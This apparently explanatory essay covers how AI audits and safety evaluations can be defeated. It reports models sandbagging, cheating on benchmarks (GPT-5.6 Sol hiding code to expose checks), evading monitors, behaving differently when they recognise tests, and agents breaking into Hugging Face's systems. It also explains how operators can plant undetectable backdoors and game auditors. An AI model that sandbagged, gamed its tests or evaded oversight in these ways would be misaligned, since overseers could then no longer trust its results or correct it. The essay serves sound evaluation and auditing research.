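Something similar happened with Meta's Ad Library, a tool that lets regulators and researchers search for fraudulent advertisements. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators were searching for, ran the same searches itself and deleted the scam advertisements that came up. The regulators therefore saw far fewer scam advertisements than other search terms would have shown them.

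An operator that knows the questions needs to falsify very few answers. Suppose an auditor checks that the rates at which a bank's model approves men and women differ by no more than a set limit. If the gap exceeds the limit by *d*, the bank has to change at least *d* × *n* answers to hide it, where *n* is the size of the smaller group. With 200 men, 200 women and a gap one percentage point over the limit, that is 0.01 × 200, or two answers out of 400. If the smaller group has only 40 people, one answer is enough.

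Some researchers have asked whether an auditor could prevent this by choosing its questions carefully. In manipulation-proof auditing, the auditor's conclusion has to hold for every model that would have given the same answers, because the operator might switch to any of them afterwards. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that if the operator's type of model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, no way of choosing questions does better than choosing them at random.

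For example, suppose that a bank has 1,000 possible customers, half of them men and half women, and that the auditor asks about 50 of each and finds equal approval rates. The bank then switches to a model that repeats those 100 answers, approves the other 450 men and rejects the other 450 women. The gap between the groups is now 90 percentage points, and it could just as well be 90 points in the other direction. The auditor's uncertainty is

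2 − (0.1 + 0.1) = 1.8,

where 2 would mean that the audit had ruled nothing out and the two 0.1s are the shares of each group that the auditor asked about. Which customers it chose makes no difference. Only asking about more of them helps, and a language model can receive so many different prompts that 300 are a negligible share.

Godinot and colleagues also tested four common types of model on three data sets about students, defendants and incomes. The more easily a type of model could fit random answers, the more room it left for manipulation. For the most flexible models, the uncertainty came close to the maximum of 2 on two of the three data sets. Simple models were much easier to audit if the data set was large. The experiments did not include language models, which are far more flexible than any model in the study.

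An auditor who can only send queries therefore can't rule out that an operator who recognises its questions is giving everyone else different answers. This is a worst-case result. A random sample still gives a fair estimate of the model that answered it, and the theorem gives no advantage to an operator that can't recognise the sample and doesn't change its model afterwards.

Asking the operator to explain the model's decisions doesn't solve the problem either, because the operator can supply an innocent explanation that matches most of them. Researchers call this fairwashing. For example, a bank might show that a simple rule about income and debt reproduces 95 percent of its model's decisions, when the model actually uses postcodes and treats the other 5 percent of applicants unfairly.

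Knowing something about the right answers in advance can help an auditor detect manipulation. If a bank changes some of its answers to look fair, for example, an auditor that knows which borrowers repaid their loans may notice that the answers are suspiciously inaccurate. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) gives a method for setting the threshold at which such an auditor should suspect manipulation. But as Godinot and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper, this works only if the operator doesn't know exactly what the auditor knows. Otherwise, the operator can adjust its false answers to fit that knowledge.

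Their own solution hides which questions count:

1. The two sides agree on a large collection of questions, say 2,000.
2. The operator answers all of them and commits to the answers.
3. The auditor retrieves 400 answers using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading entries in a database without its owner learning which ones.

Retrieval takes only about a tenth of a second per entry from a one-gibibyte database. The auditor learns no more about the model than in an ordinary test with 400 questions. But the operator can no longer pass reliably by changing two answers, because it doesn't know which two will matter.

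To catch the changes, the auditor includes some questions for which it already knows the model's usual answer, perhaps because it asked them earlier as an ordinary customer. If it includes five and the operator has an 80 percent chance of failing to recognise each one, the auditor has only about a 2 percent chance of detecting tampering when two of 400 answers are changed. According to the formula in the 2026 paper, the operator could change 220 of the 2,000 answers and still pass with at least 95 percent probability. The auditor's five questions would then give it about a 37 percent chance of detecting the tampering.

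The improvement is probably smaller than this suggests. Godinot and colleagues prove only that the number of changes given by their formula is enough for a cheat, although they present it as the number required. A standard approximation suggests that about 85 changes would be enough, which lowers the chance of detection to about 16 percent. In their experiments, which use the same formula, hiding the questions often doubled the chance of detection, but that chance stayed very low for a set of social media posts in which the smaller group made up only 8 percent.

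The method would also need changes for the hospital test. The developer could answer all 2,000 prompts with a more cautious model, and then it wouldn't matter which prompts counted. Only the questions with known answers could expose this substitution. Language models answer partly at random, so a single different answer proves little, and the auditor would have to compare rates over many answers.

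More access to the operator's work helps against some kinds of manipulation but not others. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) considers an operator that wants a particular decision, such as the rejection of one loan applicant. The operator can train a model normally and then edit its internal numbers by hand, or it can train many reasonable models of similar accuracy and keep one that happens to reject the applicant.

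| What the auditor receives | Can it find a hand-edited model? | Can it find a model picked from many? |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and outputs | No | No |
| The above, and the ability to query the model | No | No |
| The above, and the training data and code | Yes | No |
| The above, and a plan registered in advance | Yes | Yes |

Editing works because an operator can change one answer of a model with enough parameters and leave the rest alone. On four standard data sets about credit, income and rearrest, Chou and colleagues could reverse the decision for all but one of the people they considered, while keeping the model's measured error within 1 percent of the original. Picking from many models had smaller effects, but it leaves no evidence for an auditor to find, because the disclosed code does produce the disclosed model. In a study of wildfires in California, each method could reverse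 the estimated effect of climate change.

The table assumes that fear of penalties will keep operators from supplying false documents. An operator willing to invent its training code could get past the safeguard in the third row. Proofs of training would make this harder, but Chou and colleagues note that such proofs show only that a training run could have produced the model, and the operator still chooses the training data.

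### Limiting the evaluator's effort

An operator with an unsafe model may not have to cheat if the evaluator has too little time. Suppose an evaluator has a 10 percent chance each day of finding a way around a model's safeguards. The probability that it succeeds is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent, within three days and 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96 percent, within 30 days. If the evaluator finds nothing, the operator can truthfully publish "no serious problems found" after either test.

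A narrow interface has the same effect. The operator might allow only a few hundred requests a day, or only single messages, although customers can hold long conversations and connect the model to other software. The operator might also discourage elicitation, the effort to bring out a system's best performance, for example by forbidding the evaluator to train the model further. Sandbagging, in which the system itself underperforms, is a separate problem. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. They want auditors to define their own measures and criteria instead of just checking the ones a company has chosen.

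A short or restricted test mainly weakens claims about what the model can't do. The registered plan should therefore state the minimum number of working days, the number of attempts, the tools and the kind of access. The evaluator should also publish any request the operator refused. If the operator has better ways of eliciting dangerous answers than the evaluator, the plan can require the operator to share them.

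It is still hard to know how much effort is enough. One way to judge is to have two teams search separately, then use the overlap in their findings to estimate how many weaknesses remain. If one team finds 12 weaknesses, the other finds 10, and six of these are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The teams have found 16 different weaknesses, so about four remain. The estimate is likely to be too low, because both teams tend to miss the same difficult ones. Using a second team also roughly doubles the cost.

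Operators have the opposite incentive for abilities they want to advertise. They can try many prompts and settings on a test and report the best score. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured this on 11 open models and found that the winning configuration's score consistently overstated performance. Evaluators can overstate dangerous abilities in the same way if they try 50 styles of attack and report the success rate of the best one. They should choose the style on one set of prompts and measure its success rate on another.

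### A procedure for the hospital claim

The parties could put several of the hospital board's requirements into practice as follows:

1. **Commit.** The developer publishes a hash of the complete system, including any filters, before the evaluator finishes writing the prompts.
2. **Register.** The developer and the evaluator enter the test in a public register. The entry contains the claim, the grading guide, the pass mark, the agreed effort and a deadline, and lists every earlier test of this system or a related version. If no result appears by the deadline, the test counts as failed.
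3. **Sample.** The evaluator writes 600 prompts and publishes a hash of each. A public lottery number then selects 300, and the other 300 remain for a later test.
4. **Run.** The test takes place in protected hardware or an independent laboratory. If someone interrupts the test, a restart requires a new entry in the register.
5. **Publish all.** The register shows every result, including failed and abandoned tests.

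The developer can still try 27 versions on its own prompts and enter the one that looks safest, as in ordinary product development. The 300 test prompts played no part in that choice, so if the chosen version's true failure rate is 1 in 100 or more, the chance of 300 clean answers is at most 5 percent.

Registering all 27 versions and testing each one with fresh prompts would raise the total chance of a lucky pass, as repeated tests of a single version do. To keep that total at 5 percent, each version would need about 625 clean answers instead of 300.

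At ten prompts a day, the evaluator needs about 60 working days to write the prompts, and a small company may be unable to pay for that time. Some developers will also refuse the procedure because it makes their failures public. Others could get around the register by hiring an evaluator to run the test in secret, then registering a second test only if the first went well. The second test would still be sound if it used fresh prompts, but the developer could drop a model that failed the first without the board ever learning of the failure. Evaluators could prevent this by refusing to run any unregistered test.

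## Testing a system that may behave differently under test

A developer could follow that whole procedure and still leave the hospital board with a wrong idea of its model, if the model is more cautious in tests than with real users.

An operator can build such a model on purpose by locking an ability behind a password. A correctly run test then measures what people without the password can get from the model. That may be the right measure for a claim about ordinary users, but it doesn't show what the operator, or anyone who buys the password, could do with the same weights.

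A model can also learn to hold back without anyone intending it. If training rewarded caution mainly on prompts that looked like safety tests, the model may be cautious mainly on such prompts. A more capable model might work out that a high score on a test of dangerous abilities leads to restrictions, and deliberately fail to avoid them. A correct run then shows only how the model behaves when its input looks like a test, and even an honest operator can't warn the evaluator about a problem it doesn't know exists.

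There is less evidence of models underperforming strategically than of operators making them underperform. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that current models sometimes reason explicitly about holding back in training if they know enough about their situation, but rarely act on that reasoning consistently. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that when researchers pushed its newest flagship model to evade monitoring in tests, the model sometimes escaped detection by underperforming.

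A system that exploits the scoring, for example by finding the file of expected answers and copying them, usually gets a score that is too high. A run marked correct shows that the system met the scoring rule, but not that it did the task. Unlike underperformance, exploiting the scoring often leaves evidence in the run's log, so an evaluator who reads the log has a fair chance of noticing it.

### Can models tell a test from ordinary use?

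A model can treat tests differently only if it can detect some difference between tests and real use. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in *EvalDetectBench* with 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed each record to 12 models and asked each model up to five questions, such as whether the purpose was to get a useful result or to measure performance. A record's score was the share of answers that called it a test.

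Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen test record gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6), and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Li and colleagues built on a 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues, in which the best of nine models reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks where the model acts as an agent. The two studies used different sets of records, so the figures don't show how much models improved between them.

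These benchmarks may partly measure how judges react to writing style. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues found that which model had produced a real-use record explained 11 percent of the variation in the scores. Every judge rated records from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. A set of questions that works well for one model can also understate another's AUROC by up to 0.08.

Asking a model whether it is looking at a test also suggests that it might be. Li and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on what models would recognise unprompted. The results are an upper bound only if the models answer honestly. Nobody has verified that they do, and a model that underperforms on other tests could underperform on this one too.

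Researchers can look inside the model instead of asking it whether it is being tested. They train a probe, a simple statistical classifier, on the model's activations, which are the internal numbers it computes while processing text. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes separated test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) also found that probes could separate the two, and concluded that models may easily recognise current deception tests as artificial. A probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model's behaviour depends on it.

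Evaluators also count how often a model mentions being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, does this alongside direct questions, and compares its tests with records of its staff's everyday work with a coding assistant. Its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that some awareness of being tested may be unavoidable, because many of the risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in real use. The hospital test also has this problem, because a model may have good reason to think that 300 requests for help with attacking hospitals come from an evaluator.

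How often models mention being tested gives only a lower limit on how often they notice it. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 system card in which Anthropic reported that the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. They also cite a finding that models without written reasoning mention it less than 1 percent of the time, but these models may still notice without saying so.

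OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would go beyond its authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. Astra did so 0 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra also wrote much more about being evaluated than Sol did, according to Transformer, a news site about AI. One would expect a 0 percent rate from a better-behaved model, but also from one that recognises such tests. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI changed it to say that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

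### Changing the model's awareness

A model's awareness of being tested matters for a claim only if it changes what the model does. Researchers can check this by making the model more or less inclined to treat its situation as a test and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model trained to produce a certain marker in tests. Adding a sentence to the system prompt stating that this was an evaluation made the marker more frequent, while a sentence stating that it was not brought the marker's frequency close to zero. Telling the model that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because an evaluator can test a deployed model too. The experiment shows that a one-sentence instruction can change a model's behaviour substantially, but this model had been trained to react to tests, and other models may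 respond less.

Anthropic tried something similar on Claude Opus 4.6, without such training, by suppressing the internal representations linked to evaluation awareness. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes a passage reporting that this modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and had limited effects on other tests. Anthropic considered two explanations. The model may be more likely to help with misuse in real use than in tests, which would make the tests too optimistic. Or considering whether it is being tested may be part of how the model detects misuse anywhere. In that case, the suppression disabled a safeguard that also works in real use, and the tests would not be too optimistic.

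*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes tests in which removing a model's reasoning about being evaluated could similarly increase its covert actions. These results don't establish that the models have a hidden plan. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that pushing one open model's activations towards sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) raised its evaluation awareness about as much as pushing them towards scheming. A model might behave well in a test simply because that seems to be what the tester wants, though for the hospital board the motive makes no difference to the number.

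### Correcting the 1 percent limit

The zero-failure bound, which gave a limit of about 1 percent from 300 clean answers, assumed that the system behaves the same in tests and in use. Suppose instead that the system recognises a fraction *r* of the test prompts and always answers those safely. Let *p* be its rate of dangerous help on all other requests, including those from real users. The chance that a test prompt gets dangerous help is then (1 − *r*) × *p*. The 300 clean answers limit that product to 1 percent, so the limit on *p* itself is

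1% / (1 − *r*).

| Share of test prompts recognised (*r*) | Limit on the rate in use after 300 clean answers | Clean answers needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | about 300 |
| 0.5 | 2% | about 600 |
| 0.9 | 10% | about 3,000 |
| 0.99 | almost 100% | about 30,000 |
| 1 | none | no number is enough |

If a model recognizes some prompts as tests, the evaluator can in principle compensate by using more prompts. But the evaluator would have to know *r*, and a model that recognizes one prompt in a series may well recognize the rest.

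*r* can't be calculated from an AUROC alone, because it also depends on the threshold at which the model treats a request as a test. Suppose a model's suspicion scores for tests and for real requests follow bell curves of equal width, with an AUROC of 0.89. If it mistakes 10 percent of real requests for tests, it recognises about 67 percent of tests. It is also cautious on the real requests it mistakes for tests, so the limit on its overall rate in use is 0.9 × 1% / (1 − 0.67), or a little under 3 percent. If it mistakes half of real requests for tests, it recognises about 96 percent of tests and the limit is about 12 percent.

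These are worst cases, in which the model behaves differently every time it suspects a test. The experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 suggests a smaller effect for that model. The evaluator can reduce *r* by writing prompts that resemble real requests in length, tone and setting. But without an upper limit on *r*, the board can't quantify the rate in use.

### A game of hiding and finding

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether evaluators can catch a model that is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. A red team of three or four people prepared five models and chose the tests. A blue team of the same size had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests, without knowing how the red team had trained the models. The blue team could compare each model with a small one that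 it knew to be harmless.

In the first of the game's two phases, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and inspect activations. In the second, it had 80 person-hours and could also train the models.

| Model | What the red team had done | Verdict in phase one | Verdict in phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Trained a 70-billion-parameter model to imitate an 8-billion one on many tasks, unless it received a password | Harmless (wrong) | Sandbagging (right) |
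| Oak | Did the same for hacking exercises only, with a detail of formatting as the password | Sandbagging (right) | Harmless (wrong) |
| Baobab | Added a habit of double negatives to a harmless model | Sandbagging (wrong) | Sandbagging (wrong) |
| Maple | Made a harmless model switch between languages | Sandbagging (wrong) | Harmless (right) |
| Yew | Padded a harmless small model so that it looked bigger | Sandbagging (wrong) | Sandbagging (wrong) |

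In phase one, the blue team judged one of the five models correctly and recommended deploying only Cedar. It accused all three harmless models in phase one and two of the three in phase two. In an easier trial game, where the three harmless models had no odd habits, it had accused none of them.

These counts are too small to give a false-alarm rate, as Taylor and colleagues say. Even three false alarms out of three would be compatible with a true rate as low as 37 percent. The red team had also designed its harmless models to look suspicious, and the rules rewarded the blue team for stating extreme confidence. An evaluator might do better with an ordinary model, but might not if the operator is dishonest.

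Reading the answers didn't expose Cedar's sandbagging, because Cedar made the mistakes of a real weaker model, which don't look deliberate. The automated readers did find much that looked suspicious in harmless models. One flagged Baobab partly because its score of 49.9 percent seemed too close to half to be an accident. Trying different prompts was no more reliable. The blue team used 16 system prompts, including Bible verses, and found that irrelevant ones could raise a harmless model's score as much as a sandbagger's.

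Asking the models outright doesn't work well either. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to several ordinary open models. One Llama model falsely confessed on 3 of the questions and another on 6, while three models from other families gave no false confessions.

Probes for deception did better. Their scores were raised for Cedar on many tests, which was the best evidence in phase one, but double negatives also set them off, and the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them. Only after the game did the researchers try adding random noise to the weights. This sometimes raised a sandbagger's test score, but it often raised the unlocked model's score too.

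### Recovering a hidden ability by training

The best method in the game was to fine-tune the suspect model, meaning to train it a little further, on a single correct example. The blue team trained it many times on a stronger model's solution to one task, then tested it again. One worked problem can't teach a model much chemistry or programming, so if its score jumps across the whole test, it probably had the ability already.

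This recovered the full ability of both sandbaggers. Cedar's scores rose above the level it reached with its password. An evaluator with a method that works can still miss a sandbagger if time runs short. Oak gained about 35 percentage points on the hacking exercises, but the researchers discovered this only after the game, because the blue team had run out of time before it could train any model to use tools.

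The method is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Baobab, which was not sandbagging, gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions after the same training, so an evaluator can't treat every gain as proof of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use training of this kind to bring out whatever the model can do, whether or not they suspect sandbagging.

The hospital claim is about how often the system helps as it stands, and fine-tuning changes that behaviour. If an evaluator trained the model on one dangerous answer and then counted dangerous answers, the count would show only what the weights can do after such training. The method is more useful for a claim such as "this model cannot find a working attack on a hospital network", where the worry is hidden skill.

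Even there, training can fail. The evaluator needs a correct solution to train on, and for open-ended research nobody may have one. Training on the wrong task may not help, since Oak's hacking score didn't change after training on other subjects. Training the models to stop refusing requests didn't raise either sandbagger's score. Taylor and colleagues also warn that it may be easier to restore performance in a model trained directly to underperform than in one that underperforms for its own reasons, because the latter might do well during the extra training and still underperform elsewhere.

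If the evaluator can judge solutions but can't write them, it can use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task repeatedly and training strengthens the attempts that score well. A model can defeat this by never trying properly. One common algorithm strengthens the attempts that beat their group's average. If a group has 16 attempts and all of them fail, none beats the average and the model learns nothing about the task. A model that limits its successes to one in 10,000 attempts would produce a success in only about 0.16 percent of groups of 16.

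Jang and colleagues trained models to hold back in this way and found that they resisted reinforcement learning on biology and programming tasks while performing normally on related ones. Training on good examples quickly recovered the ability, and monitors that read the models' outputs could detect the behaviour. But Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since built a model that mostly withstands light fine-tuning and recovers the ability only after longer training. An evaluator who finds no hidden ability through fine-tuning should therefore also report how much fine-tuning they did.

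### One model, three time horizons

METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model revealed the secret checks on its work by hiding code in its trial submissions. In another, it extracted the source code that contained the expected answer.

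| How METR counts the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The highest figure, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours, and both come from the same runs of the same model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest figure would put GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

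The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change the result. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 70 percent if it counts as success, and 50 percent if the evaluator drops those four tasks. METR's estimates differ by much more, because the time horizon depends on the longest tasks and dropping the cheating attempts left no data for several of them.

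Someone who wants to know whether the model can do honest software work might prefer the lowest figure, 11.3 hours. But that could understate its ability, because the model might have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on without cheating. Someone worried about break-ins might count an exploit as a skill, though not the one the task was meant to measure. The 71-hour figure isn't a sensible compromise, because a model may cheat on the very tasks it finds hardest. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

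The usual rule also depends on catching the cheating, because an undetected exploit counts as a success. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of others, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so a measurement meant to be independent relied partly on the operator's figures.

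The effect is sometimes smaller. Anthropic improved its method for detecting unintended solutions to BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, and found three more in Claude Opus 4.6's best single-agent run. Marking them wrong lowered the score from 83.97 to 83.73 percent. Readers can't tell from a published score whether the effect is large or small, so a registered test plan should specify how the evaluator will count cheating, and the report should give the score under each counting rule.

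### Backdoors that testing cannot find

A password lock is a simple backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes a model's output when the input contains a trigger. The blue team in the game had some chance of finding password locks, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an operator can plant backdoors that no practical test will find. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the model's decision on any application by altering a few details, such as the last digits of the amount.

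One of their proofs applies to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) that the inspector can only query. The company builds a second version that checks whether the fine details of the input form a valid digital signature, and changes its answer if they do. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the two versions differ. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help an inspector make new ones. The proof assumes that forging digital signatures is infeasible, which anyone who relies on a signed test report also assumes.

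Another proof, by Goldwasser and colleagues, covers inspectors who have the complete model and its training data. If the company follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from, no efficient procedure can distinguish the result from an honestly trained model. They proved this only for two simple kinds of model, one using a method called random Fourier features and the other a network with a single hidden layer. Each proof assumes that a certain mathematical problem is too hard for any feasible computation. For the Fourier method, the problem is about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and for the single-layer network, it is about finding a hidden cluster in a random graph.

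The proofs rule out a general guarantee from queries alone, whether the evaluator sends 300 prompts or 300 million. However, they don't show that someone can hide a backdoor in a large language model from an inspector who has its weights.

The hospital claim could still be true of a model with such a backdoor. It concerns how often the model gives dangerous help on requests drawn from a collection, and prompts with a valid signature would be too rare there to affect that rate. But a claim that the model will never help anyone attack a hospital would be false, because whoever held the key could get that help.

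A backdoor can be removed without being found, but the known methods can fail. Further training can disrupt some backdoors, though Goldwasser and colleagues show how to make signature-based backdoors survive it. Adding random noise to each input can destroy the trigger if the defender knows how much the trigger changes the input. However, an operator that knows how much noise to expect can use a larger trigger.

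### What internals and training records add

An evaluator who has the weights can fine-tune the model, train probes and suppress evaluation awareness. Fine-tuning exposed Cedar, so for claims about what a model can't do, access to the weights, or at least to a fine-tuning service, is probably more useful than thousands of extra prompts. Probes and suppression are less dependable. The Cedar result suggests a probe can detect broad sandbagging, but a probe didn't work on Oak, and operators and evaluators still have no settled way to tell a true alarm from a false one.

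Written reasoning is easier to use because anyone can read it. It is the natural place to look for underperformance that a model has to plan and for cheating, and METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning. It doesn't help with a model like Cedar, which learned its habit directly and doesn't need to plan it. Written reasoning may also be becoming less useful. eWeek reports that, according to OpenAI, monitors can learn substantially less from Astra's reasoning than from GPT-5.6 Sol's, though much of the evidence comes from tests designed to defeat the monitors.

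Training records are most useful against a dishonest operator. Complete records of Cedar's training would have shown the imitated answers. To guard against planted backdoors, whoever checks the records for completeness must also check the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier could supply these numbers, or that several servers could generate them jointly, in which case only one server would need to be honest.

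If nobody intended the underperformance, the records contain no incriminating example, but they can still show what the developer rewarded. A developer that penalises suspicious sentences in a model's written reasoning may teach the model to leave them out, and METR credits OpenAI with avoiding this with GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator can also run the same test on each saved checkpoint to see whether misbehaviour fell before the model began to mention being tested or only afterwards. A clean result is weaker evidence of good behaviour the later that fall came.

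METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR says it might worry more if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, since training could have taught the model to avoid detection. It does not think an ordinary pre-release test could settle whether that had happened, because an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

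## What outside evaluators may see and publish

A developer that gives outside evaluators access to its internal systems negotiates the terms with them. Those terms affect what the evaluators can find out and how much of it the hospital board will read.

### Claims that a test cannot settle

Suppose the developer of the hospital model also claims that training never rewarded the model for hiding its mistakes, that no copy of the model has tried to get around security controls while doing the company's own programming work, and that an engineer reviews every alert from the company's monitoring software within a day. No test of the finished model could refute any of these claims. Two models that behave alike can have very different training histories, earlier copies may have done things the current one never does, and the engineers' habits aren't part of the model.

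Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) supports its title claim with a real case. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's computers. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, they were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. The problem arose well before any release, so tests of a final version could not have caught it. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model, and that late tests are even less reliable because models may recognize that they are being tested. Apollo does this kind of work and would like to do more of it, but readers can judge the argument without trusting Apollo.

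In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), the concern is subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' safeguards. A developer should be able to claim the following:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests and red teaming find no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

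Ordinary testing addresses only the claim about tendencies. To check the others, someone has to read the training data and rewards, search the logs of internal use, and try to fool the monitors. Apollo therefore wants embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with ongoing access to its systems.

### Four kinds of access

| Access | Claims it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
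| Queries to the model | How often the system, as served, gives dangerous help | How the developer trained it and what happens inside the company |
| Internals, such as weights, activations and saved checkpoints | What the model could do after further training, and when a behaviour first appeared | Why the developer trained it that way, and how staff use it |
| Documents and records, such as training data, code, monitoring logs and incident reports | What training rewarded, and what the model did in recorded internal use | Events that nobody recorded and files that the operator holds back |
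| Staff | Whether people follow the written procedures, and where the records have gaps | Whatever employees don't know, remember wrongly or are afraid to mention |

Outside evaluators have usually had access through queries. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it coordinated outside tests of abilities such as working alone for long periods and deceiving overseers. Tests like these can support the hospital claim because that claim is about a rate.

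Checking the claim about alerts requires access to records and probably to staff. Suppose the evaluator picks 300 of the log's 20,000 alerts at random and finds that an engineer reviewed every one within a day. By the same arithmetic as for 300 clean answers, the evaluator can conclude with 95 percent confidence that engineers missed the deadline for fewer than 1 in 100 of the logged alerts. But if nobody installed the monitoring software on one group of machines, those machines produced no alerts, and the log doesn't show the gap. An engineer who worked on the installation might mention it early in an interview.

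The engineer might also be wrong, or might have left the team before someone fixed the problem. The evaluator can then check which machines send data to the monitor. Interviews are most useful for helping an evaluator decide where to look, and records can confirm or correct what people remember.

Even evaluators with full access would still have to get through all the material. According to Mother Jones, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI for the inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' reports often missed key details or were overconfident.

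Six people who each read 100 records a day for 80 working days get through 48,000. If a training run produced ten million records, that is about 0.5 percent of them. A random sample of this size would almost certainly include a fault that affects 1 record in 1,000. If only ten of the ten million records contain the fault, the chance of reading at least one of them is about 5 percent. Automated searches can cover the rest, but then the conclusion depends on how well the search tool recognises the fault.

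### The four AI Assurance Levels

Relying parties need to know how far an audit depended on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 to express this:

- **AAL-1** corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more non-public information. They depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole company.
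- **AAL-3** goes further in the same direction. Auditors take fewer assumptions for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, but they still can't exclude a well-planned deception.
- **AAL-4** lets auditors rule out materially significant deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for every developer of highly capable AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 neither technically nor organisationally feasible yet, and want governments, philanthropists and companies to pay for research and early trials. The unsolved problems with hardware and logs support their view, because an auditor can't rule out deception while a machine's owner might be able to forge its attestations or an undeclared second data centre might exist.

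Only an AAL-4 audit would be sound against a dishonest operator. An audit at AAL-1 or AAL-2 can expose mistakes, self-deception and clumsy fraud, which probably account for most false claims, but its conclusions still depend on the company not deceiving the auditor skilfully.

The higher levels cover the whole company because a sound result about one part can give a false picture of the risk. For example, the hospital model might pass its test honestly while the developer stores the weights so carelessly that a thief could copy them and train the safeguards away. The more assurance auditors are meant to provide, the more access they need to information such as training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on site under a strict nondisclosure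 agreement, or having an AI summarise it.

Some of the people who wrote this proposal work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which now assess developers from inside, so they stand to gain from demand for audits. But the scale rates even the best current practice, including their own, at the lowest of its four grades.

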